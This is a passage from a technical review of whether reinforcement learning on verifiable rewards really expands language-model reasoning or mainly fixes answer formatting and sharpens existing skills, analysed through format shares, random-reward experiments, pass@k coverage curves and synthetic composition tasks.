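Most claims that reinforcement learning expands reasoning concern mathematics, where format accounts for a much smaller share of the gain. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, between 96% and 97% of the readable answers came from outputs that contained a box, for both starting and trained models. Extractors that read only the last box therefore measured almost the same gain as the fixed extractor. So for these models and prompts, differences in where the answer appears cannot explain the improvement in mathematics.

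The result also does not hold for the one larger model with gains to divide. Lyu tested Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, and found a format share of 2.1%, with a 95% interval from about −18% to 20% based on nine comparisons. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the estimate is far below that. The 32B starting model already boxed its answer nearly every time the prompt asked for it, and both models seldom did so without that request. The different result at 32B might come from the model's size, the training recipe or the particular pretrained model, and one pair of models is not enough to tell which.

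The method could not be used on Qwen2.5-1.5B because almost all of that model's outputs ran to the 2,048-token limit. Excluding it is sensible, but the 82% therefore leaves out the pretrained model with the most obvious scoring problem. An output that never reaches an answer is also wrong under both extractors, so if training teaches the model to finish, the whole improvement counts as fixed gain.

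This limitation had a large effect in one of Lyu's pilot tests, which gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a different prompt on MMLU. The harness extractor reported a gain of 18.0 points and the fixed extractor 12.4, so the format share was only 31%. But the fixed extractor could read an answer in just 54.8% of the starting model's outputs and 75.8% of the trained model's. Among the answers it could read, accuracy was nearly the same, so that

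starting score = 0.548 × 0.558 = 30.6%

trained score = 0.758 × 0.567 = 43.0%

About 12 of the 12.4 points came from stating a readable answer more often, and less than one came from greater accuracy on stated answers. With the 5.6 points of format gain included, almost all of the reported 18 points came from the model more often giving an answer that the harness extractor could read. The newly answered questions may have been harder than the rest, in which case steady accuracy would hide some improvement. Even so, the low format share is misleading here because it covers only the last of the four steps that a correct answer has to get through, and leaves out the larger gain from stating a readable answer more often.

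A fixed extractor can also make a trained model's score too low. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved the answers to places that Lyu's extractor doesn't check, and the measured score fell by 19 points.

### Training with rewards that ignore correctness

Researchers can also estimate the importance of format by rewarding format alone. If a model improves almost as much when any boxed answer earns a reward, most of its gain did not depend on rewarding correct answers. In the one-example study, rewarding any readable answer gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B about 77% of the improvement it got from rewarding correct ones. Shao and colleagues found a smaller share for the 7B model after 300 training steps.

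| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The most common of 64 answers | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 63.2% |

These figures come from the first version of the paper, published in June 2025. The abstract of the February 2026 revision still includes the 29.1 and 21.4 but no longer mentions the format reward. An announcement before the first version gave 16.4 for that reward. If 64.3% is a fair starting score, the format-trained model has gained nothing, while the model trained on correct answers is still 14 points ahead.

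Shao and colleagues show that the 13.8 points reflect more than a format gain. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it cannot run the code and must predict the output itself. These answers are correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary language. Training with almost any reward makes the model use code more often. To measure the effect of this shift, the team grouped the 500 problems by the style of the model's answer before and after 150 training steps.

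| Style before → after | Correct-answer reward: problems | Accuracy | Format reward: problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 165 | 63.6% → 72.1% | 314 | 60.8% → 67.5% |
| Code → language | 160 | 58.1% → 78.1% | 11 | 63.6% → 45.5% |
| Language → code | 72 | 27.8% → 77.8% | 152 | 23.7% → 78.3% |
| Language → language | 103 | 28.2% → 88.3% | 23 | 56.5% → 91.3% |
| All | 500 | 49.4% → 78.2% | 500 | 49.4% → 71.4% |

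With the format reward, the model solved 110 more problems than before, and 83 of these came from problems where it switched from language to code. When the team withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping. The format reward had therefore mostly taught the model to use a better method it already knew. Rescoring the old outputs with a more lenient extractor would not have recovered this gain, because the model's new answers were actually correct more often.

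With the correct-answer reward, by contrast, code became more common at first and then less common, and accuracy improved most on problems that the model answered in ordinary language both before and after training. The reward also still improved accuracy when code earned nothing. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something beyond the switch to code. But this doesn't show that training expanded the model's reasoning, because the 28% starting accuracy on those problems may partly reflect answers that looped or never finished, and they name reduced repetition as another habit that training easily brings out.

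The table also shows how unstable the format-reward estimate is. At the 150-step checkpoint, the format-trained model had gained 76% as much as the model trained on correct answers. In the smoothed scores at the end of the run, it had gained 47% as much.

The gains from random rewards are harder to explain, since these rewards carry no information about correctness or format. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random rewards should push every answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace these gains to clipping, a rule that stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than 20% within an update. A token with a 2% probability reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, but a token with an 85% probability would reach it only at 102%, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model already tends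 to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes code. In runs without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, compares this explanation with two rivals and leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. One rival is that the model had seen the test, which is consistent with its ability to complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory. The other is that any sufficiently strong model can improve this way, since the effect of clipping looks too small to explain the gain and some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

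Rewards unrelated to correctness help much less with other models and on newer questions. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when Shao and colleagues trained them with such rewards. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.3 points from the format reward, 10.2 from random rewards and 15.3 from rewards for correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate all the models, rewarding correct answers did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A large gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5-Math model is therefore poor evidence of new reasoning on its own. Gains on questions the model cannot have seen are harder to attribute to old habits if they appear only when the reward depends on correctness.

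### Format first, some reasoning later

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined what changes inside a model during reinforcement learning. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned and should already follow answer formats better than a pretrained model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. They used the same autoencoder for the starting model and every later checkpoint so that they could follow each feature through training.

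Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas and breaks between steps, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then scored the answers in two ways. Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if it appears inside the answer tags taught in training, while lenient accuracy counts it with or without the tags. A short training run raised strict accuracy a great deal and lenient accuracy much less. They got nearly the same result without training by adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations as it wrote.

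| | Starting model | Features added | After short training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Answers with the trained tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues conclude that training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. The evidence is strongest for the short run, where most of the measured gain came from making existing answers readable to the extractor. *Same Answer, New Box* cites a similar observation from Xiaomi's developers that their model mainly adapted to the extractor during its first steps of reinforcement learning.

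When Du and colleagues restarted from the point where progress seemed to have stopped and trained for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose further, from 30.0% to 40.8%. By the end, 98.3% of answers had the tags, and strict accuracy was also 40.8%. Better use of the tags cannot explain the rise in lenient accuracy, though finishing more answers might.

The size of that rise is uncertain. The published percentages all fit a test of 120 problems, in which case the number of correct answers rose from 36 to 49. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both checkpoints presumably answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would be more precise.

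### What carries over to repeated sampling

A gain from better formatting at one attempt can disappear when the starting model gets many attempts. Lyu's starting models boxed close to one in four of their answers. If an extractor accepts that share of a model's correct answers, at random across samples, the effect on pass@256 depends on how hard the problem is for the model.

| Chance of a correct result per attempt | pass@1: all accepted → one in four accepted | pass@256: all accepted → one in four accepted |
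|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% → 10% | 100% → 100% |
| 1% | 1% → 0.25% | 92% → 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.025% | 23% → 6% |

On the easiest problem, the format gain is thirty points at one attempt but disappears at 256. On the other two, format errors still greatly reduce the starting model's coverage, and claims of expansion usually rest on problems this hard. So even if formatting accounts for little of the gain on an ordinary benchmark, the starting model's zeros on the hardest problems may not mean that it can't solve them.

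If the failures are systematic, extra samples will not help. We can't tell from Lyu's data whether they are, because each model answered each question only once and always chose its most likely next token. Multiple-choice tests also measure coverage poorly, since guessing at random among four options finds the right one within eight attempts 90% of the time.

Under repeated sampling, changes of method should matter less than changes of format. A starting model that sometimes writes code will try solving a problem both with and without it across a few dozen samples. It can therefore find most of the answers that a model trained with a format or random reward reaches by code on its first attempt. This would not apply to problems on which the starting model almost never chooses the method that works.

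Du and colleagues ran the only direct test by repeated sampling. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right after training. They then drew 64 answers to each problem from the starting model. It solved 23.5% of the problems on an average single attempt, 78% within 8 samples, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64, so every apparent gain in this set was sharpening.

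The starting model solved all 29 problems within 64 samples, but the 95% upper bound on the share of such problems it can't solve in that many samples is still about 10%. GSM8K is also easy for a model specialised in mathematics, and its plain-number answers are simple to extract. The result therefore provides little evidence about problems on which a starting model has failed hundreds or thousands of times.

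## Do the gains survive when the starting model is a strong pretrained one?

Gains on a single attempt do survive. Pretrained models that can already solve many competition problems answer far more of them correctly on the first try after reinforcement learning. Gains in coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, are much harder to find. In most tests of models with up to 32 billion parameters, the starting model catches up within tens or hundreds of attempts and often ends up ahead. In one exception, a 24-billion-parameter model, the starting model was still well behind after 128 attempts.

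### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, mostly on models from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which also supplied the four main models in *Same Answer, New Box*. The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Each went from pretraining to GRPO with no distillation or instruction tuning in between, and was rewarded only for correct answers.

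Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The trained models led at one attempt, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the starting models eventually passed them. The reversal was especially large for the 32B model on Minerva Math. Zeng and colleagues had found that training raised its single-attempt score there from 27.9% to 42.6%. At 128 attempts, Yue and colleagues found the starting model ahead by about 9 points, which is roughly 24 of the 272 problems.

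Curves cross like this when training makes some problems much easier and others harder. Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of its attempts. Training raises the rate to 80% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. The trained model scores 48% on a single attempt, against 2% before training, but its coverage can never exceed 60%, however many attempts it gets. The starting model's expected coverage passes 60% at 46 attempts per problem and reaches 92% at 128.

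The 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had stronger results on this test, began nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models but also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

### Did the scoring favour the starting model?

Yue and colleagues deliberately left out the solved examples that researchers usually give a pretrained model. They tested the starting model and the trained model with the same prompt, either the one from the reinforcement learning run or the benchmark's default. The trained model had therefore often been trained with that prompt, while the starting model had no examples showing where to put its answer or when to stop.

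This arrangement puts the starting model at a disadvantage. That can make the trained model look better than it is, but it can't explain why the starting model finishes ahead. A prompt that suited the starting model better would normally widen its lead. Adding solved examples might not help, though, since the wrong examples lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score in the experiments described earlier.

The handicap may have been large in a separate experiment, where Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They reported that training raised the model's single-attempt score on MATH-500 from 34.5% to 74.4%. Zeng and colleagues scored the same starting model at 64.6%, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Random sampling probably explains part of the difference between the two starting scores, but the gap is 30 points, so the prompt or extractor may well have lowered the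 score considerably too. If 64.6% is the fairer baseline, about three-quarters of the apparent 40-point gain disappears.

Yet the same starting model, despite this apparent handicap, solved 96.2% of the MATH-500 problems within 256 attempts. Its failures must have been mostly occasional, so more attempts overcame them. The handicap may be even smaller at 32 billion parameters, where *Same Answer, New Box* attributed only about 2% of the gain to format.

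Lucky guesses are a bigger threat to this result because they could help the starting model. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the correct answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked in two ways whether correct answers were lucky guesses. They asked the 7B starting model for AIME answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30. The curves for those 18 looked much like the curves for all 30. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

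Those AIME counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. The Minerva result is more reliable because many of the benchmark's answers have complicated forms that are hard to guess. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where lucky passes are rare, although the starting models there were instruction-tuned or distilled.

The sampling settings could also have lowered the trained model's coverage. At the same temperature, its answers vary less than the starting model's, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its answers were as varied as the starting model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

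### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, that the starting model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. They tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of the log probabilities of its tokens)

The team sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from the trained 7B model and measured their perplexity under the starting model. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. The perplexity of these answers was similar to that of the starting model's own more predictable answers.

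This is good evidence that training didn't produce an unfamiliar style of reasoning, at least on those two problems. It is weaker evidence about whether the starting model could have found the solutions, because perplexity averages over the whole answer. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the starting model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that step raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 1.4%, yet the starting model would almost never take it. Sampling more answers from the starting model is a more direct test.

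### What longer training does to coverage

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held back another 821 for testing. They measured coverage at several points during training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
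|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the two models nearly tie at 256 attempts. The starting model leads by less than a point on the held-out problems, and the trained model by one point, or five problems, on MATH-500. The team also tried five other training algorithms. Coverage on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the starting model, and all six trained models slightly exceeded the starting model on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues' summary that starting models "consistently surpass" the trained ones is therefore too strong for these runs, but their main point, that coverage hardly grows, holds.

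The starting model's advantage becomes clearer with more training. By step 450, it solves 5.2 percentage points more of the 821 held-out problems than the trained model does, or about 43 problems. The trained model has also lost coverage on its training problems, although its single-attempt score on them has more than quadrupled.

The small training set may have contributed to the loss of coverage. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps make almost 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, so most of the later improvement did not carry over to new problems. A run with a broader set of problems might not lose coverage in the same way.

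When the team drew 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8, coverage also improved slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

### A Mistral model that kept its lead

Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from one of the models they trained. They started with Mistral-Small-24B, a pretrained model, and trained it on about 8,000 problems from MATH. On the combined average of AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the trained model scored 13 to 30 points higher than the starting model at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. They took this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning does more than reorder answers the starting model already gives.

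The two results don't directly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues tested *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s checkpoints, but none of the four pairs in their paper includes the Mistral model. They also drew up to 1,024 answers on the same two benchmarks, eight times as many as Zeng and colleagues, so the Mistral curves could still cross beyond 128 answers.

The number of attempts can matter a great deal, as an earlier claim about a distilled model shows. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported four AIME 2024 problems that its model solved and the starting model failed to solve in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model further, it solved three within 1,024 attempts and the fourth within 5,120.

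The choice of starting model may matter just as much. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. In Mistral-Small-24B's answers to OlympiadBench, the frequency of these habits rose from almost zero to about 50% during training. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already showed these habits, which changed little during training. Zeng and colleagues think this is because Qwen2.5's pretraining included a lot of synthetic data, which also taught it to follow instructions.

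A model that rarely checks its work may fail for a long time on problems that require checking, so learning to check could produce a large gain in coverage, which would count as expansion at 128 attempts. But a habit that appears in 1% of answers would look almost absent in a chart of averages and still appear at least once in 128 attempts 72% of the time. Learning to use that habit routinely could therefore be sharpening rather than expansion.

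Format is unlikely to explain the whole Mistral gain. Before training, the model scored 78.6% on GSM8K, so the extractor could evidently read most of its numerical answers, and AIME answers are numbers too. But harder problems need longer answers, and Zeng and colleagues note that pretrained models often fail to stop properly. Sampling temperature may also contribute. Zeng and colleagues used 1.0 for their averages over 32 samples, whereas Yue and colleagues used 0.6 and found that pretrained models did worse above 1.0.

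The tests are also small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the AMC set has 40, so a 13-point lead is about nine problems. The Mistral result is a credible report of expansion within 128 attempts, but it needs the same test that Yue and colleagues gave the other models, with more samples and a check of the starting model's rejected answers.

### When a format reward punishes correct answers

Zeng and colleagues also found that rewarding format too strictly can harm models that don't yet follow instructions well. Requiring a boxed answer made these models explore less, lowered their best score and often led to overlong reasoning. The team therefore rewarded correctness alone and gave simpler prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models.

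GRPO's formula shows how the harm can arise. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct boxed answer, 0 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for any answer without a box. Out of 16 answers, a weak model gives three correct ones without boxes and 13 wrong ones in boxes. The average reward is −0.19, and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about −2.1 and each wrong one about +0.5, so the update makes the correct reasoning less likely and the wrong reasoning more likely.

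If the verifier instead accepts a correct answer wherever it appears and ignores the format, the values are exactly reversed. The three correct answers get +2.1 each, and the 13 wrong ones get −0.5 each.

A starting model that struggles with the required format can therefore make a gain look too small as well as too large, because a strict format reward may keep the model from learning as much as it could. A poor final result from a weak model is not good evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

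### How the gain changes with size

If most of the improvement came from repairing bad formatting, it should shrink as starting models get better at following instructions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* offers a rough test because it applies the same basic method to ten models. The table shows six of them, with AIME scores averaged over 32 answers per problem.

| Starting model | GSM8K, before → after | MATH-500, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after |
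|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7% → 74.4% | 29.6% → 59.0% | 0.1% → 4.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6% → 92.0% | 43.6% → 70.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9% → 95.9% | 68.6% → 82.4% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

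On school arithmetic, the weakest models gain by far the most. Format repair would produce this pattern, although the strongest models also have little room to improve on such an easy test. Mistral-7B-v0.1's 54-point gain on GSM8K is especially suspect, because after training its answers often ran to the length limit, and Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in them.

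On AIME the order is reversed. The two weakest models gain almost nothing, while Qwen2.5-32B gains 23 points. Before training, the 32B model already gave readable answers to at least 93% of the GSM8K problems, so learning where to write a number can hardly explain its improvement on AIME, a harder test that also asks for numbers. Large single-attempt gains therefore don't require a weak starting model. But these scores don't show whether the 32B model could have solved the same AIME problems before training if given more attempts.

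Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, tried to separate the two kinds of gain at different sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming, and tested them on ten benchmarks. For each problem, they first took the starting model's single most likely answer. If it was wrong and the trained model's was right, they called the change progress:

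progress = self-distillation + capability gain

Self-distillation counts the problems that the starting model solved at least once in 16 random samples, which corresponds to sharpening. Capability gain counts the problems it failed all 16 times, which corresponds to expansion at 16 attempts.

The smallest model initially missed 3,195 problems and the largest missed 1,532. Each model later solved about a quarter of the problems it had missed, or roughly 800 for the smallest and 380 for the largest. At every size, most of this progress came from self-distillation and a minority from capability gain, which was largest in relative terms for the 0.5B model.

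The share stays near a quarter, which is some evidence against a purely format-based explanation. The larger models should make fewer formatting errors, and the problems they still miss are presumably harder, yet after training they solve a similar fraction of them. But this measure of progress leaves out problems that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, so the net improvement is smaller than a quarter of the misses.

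A model that fails a problem sixteen times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 17% on it, so some of the capability gain is probably sharpening. The split also doesn't separate reasoning failures from answers that the checker could not read. Nath and colleagues had generated 100 answers per problem, so they could have run a stricter version of the same test.

Nath and colleagues ran a second experiment starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its starting score appears fair, since their 68.8% on MATH-500 is close to the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got when they gave the model only the question. Their table includes ordinary GRPO and a variant called Guide-GRPO, and they measure coverage at 16 attempts.

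| Benchmark | Start, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Start, pass@16 | GRPO, pass@16 | Guide-GRPO, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 89.6% | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| Minerva Math | 26.5% | 32.7% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1% | 39.6% | 52.2% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
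| Average of seven | 38.4% | 49.3% | 58.1% | 67.1% | 70.2% |

Ordinary GRPO raised average coverage at 16 attempts by 9 points, and the number of AIME 2024 problems solved rose from 10 to 18. Training can therefore still produce gains beyond the first attempt when the starting model is scored fairly. But Yue and colleagues found that Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from the same pretrained model, beat that model on AIME 2024 with few attempts and fell behind it with enough attempts. A clear gain at 16 attempts can therefore coexist with no gain, or a loss, at several hundred.

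Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sampled answer fails. Guide-GRPO supplies one by having the model try again with a hint, which GPT-4o has written from a human solution without revealing the steps. The algorithm then adjusts the update so that the model learns to solve the problem without the hint.

The variant improved average coverage by another 3 points over ordinary GRPO. Learning the answer format probably doesn't explain the difference, because both models had the same chance to learn it. Much of the gain came from AIME 2025, where the variant solved 14 problems and ordinary GRPO solved 9, so the gain may be partly luck. Giving hints on every problem reduced average coverage to 60.0%. Hints also bring in outside information, so the result is better evidence about how to make progress on problems the model fails than about what rewards alone can add.

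### Starting models nearer the frontier

All of these pretrained models are small compared with those that leading developers now train, and there is little evidence about the larger ones. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that their conclusion also held in a preliminary experiment with Magistral-Medium, a Mistral reasoning model that they described as trained purely with RLVR and close to the frontier. On their project page, they say they do not rule out a different result with larger models and more training data, and that they are comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero.

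That comparison would test the largest of the early RLVR runs, which started from a model with 671 billion parameters. It would also need careful scoring, because DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the six models in Liu and colleagues' study to attempt an answer. Even a very large pretrained model can therefore score zero on problems it is able to solve.

*Ring-Zero* comes closer to current scale, starting from a pretrained model of about a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off. If the early rise reflects better reasoning, a very large model can expand its coverage for a while before reaching a limit, whereas coverage stayed flat or fell in Yue and colleagues' runs.

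The same curve could come from learning to finish and format answers, since those gains also came early and then ran out in the one-example study. *Ring-Zero*'s outputs also changed greatly in length until the developers tightened the format rule. But format failures would have to be very common to make a solvable problem go unsolved in all 1,024 attempts, unless correct answers to it were already rare. Rescoring the earliest checkpoint with a more lenient answer extractor and a longer token budget would help show whether finishing and formatting explain the curve.

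In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) described MAI-Thinking-1, another trillion-parameter model, with 35 billion parameters active at a time. The company trained it from scratch without distillation from other developers' models, which removes one confound. Microsoft AI reports that the model improved steadily over a long period of reinforcement learning and reached a final score of 97.0% on AIME 2025.

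Neither result can show whether the model's coverage grew, because sharpening alone could produce both. A score of 97% on a 30-problem test also leaves almost no room for a difference in coverage, since the starting model would only have to solve the same 29 or 30 problems, given enough attempts, to match it. Testing for a difference at this scale requires much harder problems and pass@k curves for both the finished model and the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. If that checkpoint hasn't been released, only the developer can supply it.

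## Which gains cannot be put down to format?

Format can't explain a gain if the starting model already answers the same kind of problem in an acceptable format but gets the answers wrong. Several teams have built synthetic tasks that come close to this condition. On some of them, reinforcement learning takes a model from no successes to nearly complete success, and better formatting explains little of the change. Part of the gain is reliability over many steps, which is hard to distinguish from a new ability on long problems.

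### Putting known functions together

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual skills and then tested whether reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them. Each skill was a function that transforms a string of letters, and the model had to predict the output. For example, if g reverses a string and f repeats it, then f(g(abc)) is cbacba. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess from their names what they did.

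The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already fine-tuned on single functions. The team's Hugging Face data include about 118,000 examples for this fine-tuning. The team used rejection fine-tuning, in which a model answers many questions and then trains on those of its answers that a checker accepts. The model had therefore practised writing readable answers before reinforcement learning began. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that the team withheld f(g(x)) at this stage, so the model had not practised composition.

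Reinforcement learning on two-function problems then taught the model to solve combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. Two comparisons make format an unlikely explanation. Reinforcement learning on single functions gave the model the same practice with the answer format but did little for longer chains. Next-token training on the same composed problems, which would also teach the format, did not produce the ability.

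*Select and Improve* (2026) reports less success with a similar task, chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to chains of three to five problems when the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains. It brought no improvement when the fine-tuning had included only single problems, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this lack of improvement is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

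*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on chains of four string functions, where reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on composed problems reached about 40% by itself. Reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50%, with half the token budget of the failed run.

The difficulty of the training problems may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two functions, which a model that knows both functions might occasionally get right by chance. It would get chains of four right far less often, leaving GRPO far fewer successes to reinforce. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning can teach composition only when the starting model already composes correctly sometimes, and the model then generalises to longer chains.

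The effect also appears with larger models and ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs averaged 69.4% on these chains, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on the original single problems. Both models had been through reinforcement learning, so both had learned to format their answers. But the model trained on single problems could clearly already compose, since it solved 40% of the chains, and an average over eight attempts gives little information about coverage.

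### A model with a known history

Even with good controls, nobody knows exactly what data a released model such as Llama was pretrained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue, removes this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on synthetic problems, each with a known number of operations. Pretraining included worked solutions in the format used for testing, so the starting model had already learned how to present an answer.

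The team measured coverage at 128 attempts and checked the reasoning steps as well as the final answer, which removes most lucky guesses. Reinforcement learning increased coverage on problems somewhat harder than those in pretraining, but added little on problems the model had already mastered or those far beyond its range. With the same total compute, adding a stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

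This is good evidence that expansion at 128 attempts can happen without help from formatting. However, the models had only about 100 million parameters and were trained only on synthetic problems. The result shows what reinforcement learning can do under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions hold for a large general model.

### From zero to all of a hundred problems

The most dramatic result comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of programming tasks called DELTA. One group of tasks adapts *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Factories are written in a small programming language invented for these tasks, so no model can have seen it in pretraining. In the HAS problems, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a particular run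 of colours, such as blue, red, red, red.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. For any single problem, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. But all 12,800 attempts failed, so the average success rate across the set is very likely below 0.024%. After training on 742 other HAS problems, the model solved all 100.

Ordinary GRPO failed because no answer ever passed all the tests. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but the rate of fully correct programs never rose above 0.01% with this reward alone. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

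The team did not first make sure that the model could use the required format. The model had to learn the new language from a description in the prompt, and the one failed answer shown in the paper has errors of both syntax and logic. It omits the keyword that must introduce each sorting step, so the program probably wouldn't run. With the keyword added, the program would still be wrong, because it rejects any robot whose tape begins with red, even if the required sequence comes later.

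The training results are more informative than this single example. Sun and colleagues tried replacing the partial rewards with easier problems in the same language. The model first practised on three basic types, then on one of two intermediate types of similar difficulty, either matching colour patterns or reading the tape as a binary number. Training on HAS succeeded after the pattern problems but stalled after the number problems. Both routes gave the model plenty of practice with the syntax, so syntax can't have been the only obstacle.

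On a harder group of *Manufactoria* problems, which require adding colours to the front of the tape, partial rewards slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. This also suggests that the gains elsewhere did not come only from learning to write valid code. If that were enough, the model would probably have solved some of these problems too.

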